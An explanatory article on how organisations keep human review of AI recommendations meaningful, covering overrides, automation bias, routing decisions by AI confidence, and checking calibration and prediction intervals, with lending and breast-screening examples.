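# Keeping human overrides of AI sound, and stated uncertainty in use, over time

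## What an override is and when human review becomes a rubber stamp

In human review of AI recommendations, a computer system proposes a decision about a case and a person chooses whether to follow it. Banks use it for loans, and hospitals use it for diagnosis and treatment. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before putting them into effect. Whether review protects anyone depends on what the reviewer does when the system is wrong.

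A loan officer opens an application and sees "decline, 82% confident". "Decline" is the recommendation, the decision the system proposes. The officer is the reviewer, the person who can accept or reject the recommendation in this one case. If the officer approves the loan anyway, that is an override. The "82% confident" is the system's stated uncertainty, which can be any signal of how sure the system is, whether a probability, a range, a short list of options or a word like "possibly".

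Banks routinely have staff review software's lending recommendations. The OCC, the federal regulator of national banks in the US, describes in a 2026 handbook how retail lenders' software sorts applications into automatic approvals, automatic declines, recommended approvals and recommended declines. Most unsecured loans fall into one of the automatic groups. Staff generally review the recommended approvals and declines by hand. Lenders have long used the word "override". In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), bankers, researchers and campaigners were already debating the fair use of overrides. Lenders also name overrides by their direction. In the Open Risk Manual, an online reference on credit risk, a low-side override accepts a risk that the system would reject, and a high-side override rejects a risk that the system would accept.

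The reviewer's role is newer in medicine. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, describes clinicians moving from making diagnoses and drafting messages themselves to accepting, rejecting or revising an AI tool's output. The agency adds that this arrangement assumes people will review consistently and well, and that they do not always do so.

### Four possible results

Suppose that someone can later establish whether the recommendation was right. Each decision then falls into one of four cells.

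| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Recommendation right** | Good decision, which the review left alone | Good recommendation lost (under-reliance) |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Error goes through (over-reliance) | Error caught |

The table is hard to fill in because some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a declined applicant would have repaid. Also, "error caught" guarantees a good decision only when there are two options, such as approving or declining a loan. A physician can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

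Over-reliance and under-reliance are separate failures. A bank could eliminate over-reliance by ordering its officers to reject every AI recommendation, or under-reliance by ordering them to accept every one. Both failures can also occur in the same people on the same day. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions, so the advice helped overall. In 171 of those decisions, the physician was initially wrong and the AI was right. Physicians switched to the correct answer in 110 of these and failed to do so in 61. In another 48, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these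 and gave it up in 17. Under-reliance and over-reliance therefore each occurred in a little over a third of the cases where they were possible.

Rates like these depend heavily on the denominator. The 17 abandoned answers are 35% of the cases in which the physician was right and the AI wrong, but only 3% of all the cases in which the physician started out right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment with teams answering questions alongside AI systems, reports that bad advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially correct, and that they missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. The 1.7% uses the broader denominator, which may explain most of the gap between it and the 35%.

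### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

An organisation that logs only acceptances and overrides has much less information than the table above. Suppose officers at each of two banks review 1,000 recommendations and override 10, all correctly. If the system was wrong 12 times at one bank and 150 times at the other, the officers missed 2 errors at the first and 140 at the second, yet both banks report an override rate of 1%. A high override rate is also hard to interpret. The San Francisco Fed warned lenders that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own policies, in which case the officers may be right.

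Researchers also have trouble using agreement as a measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and note that agreement with the AI does not show whether people were right to begin with or how the advice affected them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a related point, that simple agreement does not distinguish people who reached the same answer independently from people who deferred. Experiments usually address this by recording the person's own answer first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the outcomes researchers can then see: people who start with the right answer may keep or drop it after wrong advice, and people who start with the wrong answer may keep or drop it after right advice. If a loan officer sees "decline" before opening the file, there is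 no independent first answer to record.

Rubber-stamping means accepting recommendations without an examination that could have led to a different decision. An officer who accepts 200 correct recommendations unread has harmed nobody yet, but would have accepted them had they been wrong. The log for those cases is identical to that of a colleague who read every page. To tell the two officers apart, someone has to check how many of the system's errors each one caught and how many of their overrides improved the decision.

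### What "82% confident" means

The officer's 82% is a confidence score, the system's estimate of the probability that its recommendation is right. The score is calibrated if recommendations with that score are right 82% of the time, which we can only determine by checking them against outcomes.

People often use "confidence interval" for a score like this, and also for two very different kinds of range. Suppose a house secures the loan, and the bank has prices for 400 comparable houses, with an average of $300,000 and a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of $40,000. A 95% confidence interval covers the uncertainty about the average price of such houses. It is roughly 1.96 × 40,000 / √400, or about $4,000 either way. A 95% prediction interval covers the uncertainty about what this one house will sell for. If prices follow a bell curve, it is roughly 1.96 × 40,000 ×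 √(1 + 1/400), or about $78,500 either way, which is about twenty times as wide. Collecting more sales shrinks the confidence interval towards zero, but the prediction interval stays about as wide as the spread among individual houses. The officer is lending against one house, so the prediction interval is the relevant one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medical decision support. AHRQ distinguishes it from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system, especially one that seldom fails. A complacent loan officer doesn't open the applicant's file, while one with automation bias may open it, see steady income and a clean history, and still follow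 the system's recommendation to decline.

The review's main experimental example is a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggested category (a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks) was always correct for the first 10 mammograms, which built up trust. It was wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops are large, but the AI was simulated and the researchers had arranged the initial run of correct suggestions. A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a much smaller effect. Experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and bad advice moved them from the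 right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, or about 7% of all such assessments, including those where the advice was sound. Good advice moved them the right way in 29 others.

Teaching people about AI seems an obvious defence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ordinary diagnostic resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the physicians, the recommendations were unmodified. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

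Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), lists marks for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the final choice and sensible next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

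These figures probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects a doctor who reads it, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. Also, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

The result may not be automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. This is a good objection, because the trial compared wrong and right advice that both came from ChatGPT. No group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial cannot show that the physicians deferred to the advice because it came from a machine. It does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect them.

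Some of the results from Chanda and colleagues fit the reply. When the AI's answer was wrong and physicians judged that none of its citations supported it, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that a citation did support the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The citations were not assigned at random, so harder questions may have come with more convincing ones. Still, people who defer to machines regardless of evidence would have given way in both situations, while these physicians mostly gave way when a citation seemed to support the AI. The mammogram study is harder to explain this way, because the radiologists were reading the image that contradicted the suggestion. Deference to the machine and persuasion by apparent evidence are probably both at work. The distinction matters for the bank's choice of remedy, because telling officers to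 distrust the computer does little about a wrong recommendation that comes with persuasive reasons.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who can't act on a bad recommendation is a rubber stamp, however alert they are. In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that involving a clinician isn't enough for meaningful oversight. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises their four conditions: the clinician must know the system, have enough time to judge its output, have the authority to dispute a recommendation, and be able in practice to step in. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) likewise says a human in the loop is an insufficient safeguard unless that person has the relevant expertise and the power to act at the right point.

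The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues met all four conditions to a fair degree, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. So meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a good review, but without them attention, training or a better display can't make any difference. An organisation can check for them before it collects any figures on overrides.

Knowledge means understanding the specific system in use, which is narrower than AI literacy. One contributor to the San Francisco Fed debate gave the example of scoring systems that don't consider an applicant's rent history. Knowing only that AI makes mistakes would not help an officer find this problem, but an officer who knows of the gap can recognise a "decline" that rests on a thin credit file and ask for the rent records.

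An officer needs enough time to open the file and, in some cases, telephone the applicant. With forty seconds per application, the officer can't examine anything. The effect of mild time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists gave in to bad advice about equally often with and without time pressure, though their errors appeared to grow larger under it.

The OCC tells its examiners to determine whether the person who approved a loan had sufficient authority under the bank's limits, and whether the documents were enough for an informed decision. But an officer can have the authority to override and still have strong reasons not to use it. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes a written justification and a manager's signature, a busy officer will learn to accept. Banks do have grounds for requiring an explanation, because overrides that nobody has to explain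 can be risky too. The same 2003 debate cites the Deposit Guaranty case, in which a lender favoured non-minority applicants when it made overrides.

The ability to intervene, the most mundane of the four, requires that the override reach the system that issues the decision before the rejection letter goes out. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, says clinicians should be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision, not just veto it. For the loan officer, that would include reopening an application after the bank has declined it.

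## Choosing which decisions a person should make

A bank that sends every recommendation to its officers leaves them little time for each one. Suppose ten officers work seven hours a day each and 2,100 applications arrive daily. Each application gets two minutes, which is too little time to telephone anyone. If software decided the 1,500 clearest applications without an officer, each of the other 600 would get seven minutes. Breast screening has a similar problem. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

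Routing by uncertainty means letting software decide the cases in which its stated confidence score is high and giving people the rest. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes an early version that Vara, a company that makes breast-screening software, worked on. The system refers an exam to a radiologist when its confidence is too low to rule out a suspicious finding. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the software alone found 84.6% of the cancers in a set of past exams, an average unaided radiologist found 87.2%, and the combination found 89.8%, with fewer false alarms than either. Software that was worse than the radiologist overall could still help, because it didn't have to decide the exams in which its confidence was low. But a test on past exams can't show how radiologists would read if they no longer saw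 the easy ones.

### When software should decide alone

"High confidence" needs a threshold. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) shows how to calculate one for decisions with two options.

Let x be the AI's probability that an applicant will repay, and suppose it is calibrated. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best automatic rule is to approve when x is above 0.5 and decline when it is below. An approval is right with probability x and a decline with probability 1 − x, so the rule's accuracy is the larger of the two, max{x, 1 − x}. This is the AI's confidence score. For example, "decline, 82% confident" corresponds to x = 0.18.

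Now let V(x) be the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing x. The bank should automate the decision when max{x, 1 − x} is greater than V(x), and otherwise leave it to a person. For example, suppose officers who see x = 0.95 are right 90% of the time. Following the AI is right 95% of the time, so the bank should automate these decisions. Suppose also that officers who see x = 0.60 are right 70% of the time. The bank should leave those decisions to them, because following the AI is right only 60% of the time.

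The officers at x = 0.95 may catch errors and still make the bank less accurate. Of 100 such applications, the AI gets 5 wrong. If the officers catch 3 of those (60%) but also overturn 8 of the 95 correct recommendations, the bank gets 90 decisions right instead of 95.

A perfectly rational reviewer would never do worse than the AI, since they could copy it unless they had good reason not to. So the accuracy argument for automation depends on people using the AI's probability badly. V(x) combines the effects of their private knowledge, effort and biases into one number for each x. An organisation can estimate V(x) without separating these effects, but it needs past cases in which people saw the AI's probability and someone later established the right answer.

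### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on about 42,000 statements derived from Wikipedia, 65.4% of them true. GPT-4o, which had no internet access, gave each statement a raw score. The researchers sorted the scores into 200 bins and used the share of true statements in each bin as the calibrated probability. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants judged 30 statements each, with the AI's probability and a link to a Google search shown for each one. Participants earned more for accurate answers.

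Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always copied the AI (73.3%), but the comparison varied widely between cases. When the AI's probability was 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When the probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following the AI. They also put less effort into cases where the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the probability was 1 than when it was 0.5.

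Reduced effort seems to explain little of the shortfall. Participants mostly trusted their own information too much, and 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting participants' neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1. Professionals may differ from these participants. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an earlier working paper, by Agarwal, Moehring and two other colleagues, in which radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. That paper also concluded that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to a person alone or to the AI alone, not to a person with AI help.

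The researchers used the July results to design policies and predict their accuracy. In September 2024, they had 2,000 new participants judge 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies.

| Confident cases | What people see in the cases they decide | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automated | Only the share of true statements among delegated cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
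| Sent to people | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Sent to people | One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Sent to people | Only the share of true statements overall | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and showed people the AI's probability in the others. Its accuracy was 2.6 points higher than human review of every case and 1.6 points higher than full automation. These gains are modest, but the policy also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

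After software had decided the confident cases, showing people the AI's probability in the remaining ones added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Those probabilities lay between 0.33 and 0.69, so they gave people little information. The researchers also calculated that an ideal statistical rule combining the AI's probability with each participant's own answer would reach 75.3%, barely above the best policy. In this task, most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and software, and very little came from having both work on the same case.

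The results differ when people must make every decision. Showing them the AI's probability then added 3.5 points, and a signal with only three levels did just as well as the exact figure. Participants saw the three levels as percentages (24%, 57% and 81%), so the test covers how finely a system should report its uncertainty, but not whether colours or words would work as well as numbers.

Showing the probability helps when V(x) is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. On the July estimates, people were right about 73% of the time when shown 0.24 and 79% when shown 0.81, an average of 76%. If the system showed the midpoint, about 0.53, in both cases, they would be right only about 63% of the time. But V(x) may not be convex. If people stop trying when they see a confident score, a vaguer signal can produce better decisions. The paper cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua that found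 such a setting.

Exaggerating the scores could compensate for people giving them too little weight. The researchers calculated that this would appear to raise accuracy to 74.7%. Once people learned to discount the exaggeration, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the prediction for honest scores.

#### With a newer model

GPT-4o is now old, so the researchers recalculated the policies for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, with web access. They used 5,000 of the statements and kept the 2024 estimate of V(x).

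| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People still get about one case in seven, but the gain over full automation shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.4. Human review of every case was slightly better than no review with the older model, but now lowers accuracy by more than three points. The results for the newer model are projections, since nobody in the experiment worked with it. People might defer more to a system with a better reputation, which would change V(x).

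The method deserves more confidence than the particular thresholds. Its predictions for the five policies were all within 1.6 points of the results, which is impressive because the researchers had not tried most of those policies before. But the participants were members of the public judging politically neutral trivia, who knew that the AI was calibrated and saw the right answer after every statement. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether an applicant repaid. The officer may also have evidence that the software lacks, such as rent records, which would raise V(x) and justify sending more cases to people. Few other experiments can help settle this. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* reports that only three of the more than 100 experiments in one meta-analysis divided tasks between people and AI.

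### Routing in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence from real decisions comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening. Its final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, AI software scored each exam's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

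A person therefore read every exam, and the software determined only whether a second person also read it. The radiologists could see the risk scores. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists viewed these marks after reading the exam without them.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim safety report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows where the cancers were among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

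| Risk score | Radiologists per exam | Exams | Cancers found | Exams per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Under standard double reading, each of those 30,464 low-risk exams would have received as much attention as each of the 2,875 that contained most of the cancers. The scores only rank exams by risk, and even among women who scored 10, about 93% had no cancer that the screening found. A ranking is enough to decide who gets a second reader, but comparing max{x, 1 − x} with V(x) requires probabilities.

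*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening in the full trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer are missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the confidence interval just excludes one that large. Gommers and colleagues also found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups,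 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear.

This is strong evidence that the whole procedure works. It doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because the AI group also had the risk scores and the marks on the images. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and all worked at one centre with one AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the effects on breast cancer deaths and on overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) remain unknown.

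### Errors that nobody sees

A Spanish trial went further and removed the human reader from low-risk exams. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot et al., 2026) compared two procedures applied in parallel to the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, software classified low-risk exams as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI procedure cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading. It also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, so it did not meet the trial's criterion for recalls.

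OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast* reports that the standard procedure found 24 cancers that the AI procedure missed, while the AI procedure found 54 that the standard one missed. The software had rated 11 of the 24 as low risk, so under the AI procedure no radiologist would have looked at them. The researchers know about these 11 only because radiologists also read every exam. A clinic using only the AI procedure would have learned of them later, if at all.

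The usual remedy is to send people a random sample of the cases in which the software is confident. If a bank automates 10,000 decisions a month and officers examine a random 200 of them, each error they find represents about 50 among the 10,000. The sample also shows whether V(x) has changed for the cases that people no longer decide. The bank should mix the sampled cases into the ordinary queue and hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded a judgement, because an officer who knows that the software was confident may accept its recommendation without examining the case properly.

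Random sampling catches common errors but often misses rare ones. If 5% of the bank's automated decisions are wrong, its sample of 200 cases will contain about ten errors. In the Spanish trial, the software rated roughly two-thirds of exams as low risk, and the 11 missed cancers amount to about one in 1,900 of those exams. A random sample of 1,000 low-risk exams would more likely than not contain none of them. When a sample of n cases contains no errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 3/n. A clean sample of 1,000 is compatible with an error rate more than five times the Spanish one.

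Someone has to settle each disagreement in the sample with better evidence, such as a later outcome or a more thorough examination, because a disagreement alone doesn't prove an error. In the fact-checking experiment, when people disagreed with confident AI scores, they were wrong more often than right.

This scheme can fail if the software's scores are miscalibrated. Suppose the software is right only 85% of the time when it reports a score of 0.95, while officers who see that score are right 90% of the time. Automating those decisions then gives the bank five fewer correct decisions per hundred, when it expected five more. Agarwal and colleagues consider calibration a fairly weak requirement, because anyone with past scores and outcomes can correct the scores, and repeat the correction as conditions slowly change. Correcting scores is easier for fact-checkers than for a bank that never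 learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. The next section explains how to check calibration.

### When a person has to decide

Some decisions need a person for reasons other than accuracy. Lång and colleagues say leaving the final decision to radiologists was a practical way to meet medicolegal requirements, given the legal and ethical uncertainty about AI that reads exams alone. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the Spanish researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions that arise when no radiologist reads low-risk exams. A later section covers what the law requires.

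Routing can also be unfair even when it improves average accuracy. Applicants with short credit histories may receive uncertain scores and wait days for an officer, while others get instant approval. An applicant whom the software declines with high confidence may have an explanation that nobody hears. A bank could respond by automating only approvals, or by letting anyone the software declines ask for a person to review the decision.

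Where people must decide every case, an organisation can still vary how much attention each case gets, as the Swedish trial did. The weakness is that a radiologist who reads low-risk exams will see thousands of normal ones for each cancer. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the software could grow over time.

### When one error costs more than another

The rule so far treats all errors as equally bad, which is seldom true. Suppose a defaulted loan costs the bank $9,000 and turning away a good customer costs $1,000. If the probability of repayment is x, automatic approval has an expected cost of (1 − x) × $9,000, and automatic decline has an expected cost of x × $1,000. The two are equal at x = 0.90, and approval is cheaper only above that.

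The same costs can change which cases need a person. Of the 100 applications at x = 0.95, 5 would default. Approving all 100 automatically costs 5 × $9,000, or $45,000. The officers caught 3 of the 5 and wrongly declined 8 good applicants, so their decisions cost 2 × $9,000 plus 8 × $1,000, or $26,000. If each review also takes $50 of an officer's time, the total is $31,000. The officers are right less often than the software but still save the bank money, because they prevent some of the defaults, which are the more expensive errors. The general rule is to automate when the best automatic decision has a lower expected cost than the human decision and its review combined.

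In screening, the trade-off is harder to state in dollars. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study of 99,489 participants in BreastScreen Norway* shows it for past exams. If software had cleared every exam with a score of 1 to 5, radiologists would have had 55% fewer exams to read, and 15 of the 688 cancers found at screening would have gone unread. Clearing scores of 6 and 7 as well would have left radiologists with 71% fewer exams and 21 unread cancers. That change would have spared them about 15,300 more exams and left six more cancers unread, or one for every 2,550 exams. Whether to make it depends on how many more cancers radiologists could find by spending that time on the remaining exams.

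## Checking that the AI's stated uncertainty is accurate

Routing by confidence score depends on the scores being calibrated, and so does an officer's decision to look harder at a "62%" than at a "95%". The bank can check calibration by comparing past scores with outcomes, without access to the system's internals.

### The reliability table

Suppose the bank has 1,500 past recommendations that it can now mark as right or wrong. It groups them by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share of each group that was right. The last two columns are in percentage points.

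| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 200 | 122 | 61% | +1 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 300 | 204 | 68% | −2 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 500 | 380 | 76% | −4 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 500 | 410 | 82% | −8 | 1.3 |

The standard error is the typical gap that chance would produce if the stated figure were true. For n cases at stated confidence p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the bottom row, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 points. Observed accuracy there is 8 points below the stated 90%, about six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gaps in the top two rows are smaller than one standard error and may be noise. The 80% row is harder to judge because its gap is 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in at least one of four rows about 10% of the time.

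The bank's scores are least accurate where it relies on them most. If it automated every decision with a score of 90%, it would make 18 errors per hundred decisions when it expected 10.

### Expected calibration error

People often reduce the table to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap, ignoring signs and weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

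Here n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total. For the bank, the weighted average is (200 × 1 + 300 × 2 + 500 × 4 + 500 × 8) / 1,500, or about 4.5 points.

The 4.5-point average doesn't show whether the system is overconfident or underconfident, or that one group has an 8-point gap, which should worry the bank. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, also defines a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in the table. Errors can cancel within a group too, as *Calibrate* (2022) points out. If the system is 5 points too confident about credit cards and 5 points too cautious about mortgages, a group with equal numbers of each will look perfectly calibrated.

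Even a perfectly calibrated system has an ECE above zero, because the ECE counts chance gaps in either direction as error. In a group at 90%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 3.4 points with 50 cases and about 1.1 points with 500. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) gives the general rule that this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of cases in the group. An ECE of 3 points may therefore be excellent in a small test but poor in a large one, and vendors' figures are comparable only if they used similar samples and the same groups.

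Finally, a well-calibrated confidence score may still not be useful. The bank's recommendations were right 74.4% of the time overall, so a system that reported "74%" for every application would have an ECE close to zero but wouldn't help officers choose which files to open. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a system can get a low score only by giving high confidence to recommendations that are right and low confidence to those that are wrong.

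### Testing intervals

The test of a prediction interval is its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. Suppose the bank's valuation software gives a 90% prediction interval for the price of each house, and 200 of the houses have since sold. The intervals contained 170 of the 200 prices, or 85%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), about 2.1 points, so coverage is about 2.4 standard errors below 90%. If the true coverage were 90%, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker than in the 90% row of the reliability table, but it is enough to act on. The bank should also count the misses on each side. If 28 of the 30 houses sold for less than the bottom of their interval, the software is overvaluing the bank's collateral.

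Intervals can have the right coverage overall and still fail badly for one group. Suppose 1,000 houses have sold, 900 in towns and 100 in the countryside, and the AI gave a 90% interval for each price. The intervals contained 837 of the town prices (93%) and 63 of the rural ones (63%). Overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, which matches the stated 90%, but the rural intervals miss almost four times as often as they should. Only a separate count for each group shows the problem, and it takes a long time to collect enough cases for small groups.

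Coverage is also easy to game with very wide intervals. An interval from $0 to $10 million contains almost every house price but gives the officer no useful information. The Winkler score, where lower is better, penalizes width as well as misses. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the price fell outside (the multiplier is 2/α, where α is the allowed miss rate, here 0.1). An interval of $260,000 to $340,000 scores 80,000 if the house sells inside it, and 280,000 if the house sells for $350,000. The $0 to $10 million interval scores 10 million for almost every house.

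### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects intervals so that they have the stated coverage. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. The version below adjusts existing intervals, and the bank could apply it to its 200 sales.

1. Hold out cases that the system did not learn from, with known outcomes. Here these are the 200 sales.
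2. Give each case an error score, the distance by which the price fell outside the interval. Prices inside get a negative score. A house with an interval of $260,000 to $340,000 scores 10,000 if it sold for $350,000 and −40,000 if it sold for $300,000.
3. Sort the scores and pick a quantile. For 90% coverage with n cases, it is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 200 cases, that is the 181st smallest. Since 170 prices fell inside their intervals, the 181st score will be positive. Suppose it is $6,000.
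4. Widen every new interval by that amount at both ends, so that $260,000 to $340,000 becomes $254,000 to $346,000.

The guarantee assumes that the new house is the same sort of case as the 200 old ones. Its error score is then equally likely to land at any of the 201 positions in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 181 is 181/201, just over 90%. Whenever it is, the widened interval contains the price. This holds however bad the original intervals were, although worse ones need more widening.

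The same steps work for a list of options, such as diagnoses. The error score is then one minus the probability the system assigned to the right answer. If the quantile is 0.85, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A long list means the case is uncertain.

The 90% guarantee holds only on average. It averages over the possible sets of held-out cases, and with only 200 cases in the set, true coverage could easily be anywhere from 86% to 94%. It also averages over all kinds of house, so coverage for rural houses can still be below 90% after the correction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of case without further assumptions. But the bank can run the procedure separately for rural houses once it has enough rural sales.

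The guarantee no longer holds if the incoming cases change. The argument about ranks requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If prices fall by 10%, a house that would have sold for $300,000 sells for $270,000. If valuation errors follow a bell curve, coverage for houses like this one drops from 90% to about 71%, but the intervals on the officer's screen look the same as before.

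### Language models

A conventional credit-scoring model calculates its probability from past cases. A language model such as ChatGPT may write "90% sure" as part of its answer, but that number need not match how often it is right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

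The average hides errors in both directions. In one set of questions, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the range was one year, they gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it was 20 years, they gave 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. A correction based on easy cases would therefore raise the stated probabilities on hard cases, which are already too high. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better on this set, with an average ECE of 3.7 points compared with 15.0 for the others.

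Newer models can still badly misjudge their chances of solving hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave an average probability of 61.7% for the 87 that met the study's conditions. It solved nine of them, or 10.3%, which is impressive mathematically but far below its forecast. The request may have inflated the scores, since the model had to list 100 problems that it rated at 50% or more. The ranking was still useful, because the model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70. A bank with scores like these could use them to set the order in which officers review files, but not to exempt any files from review.

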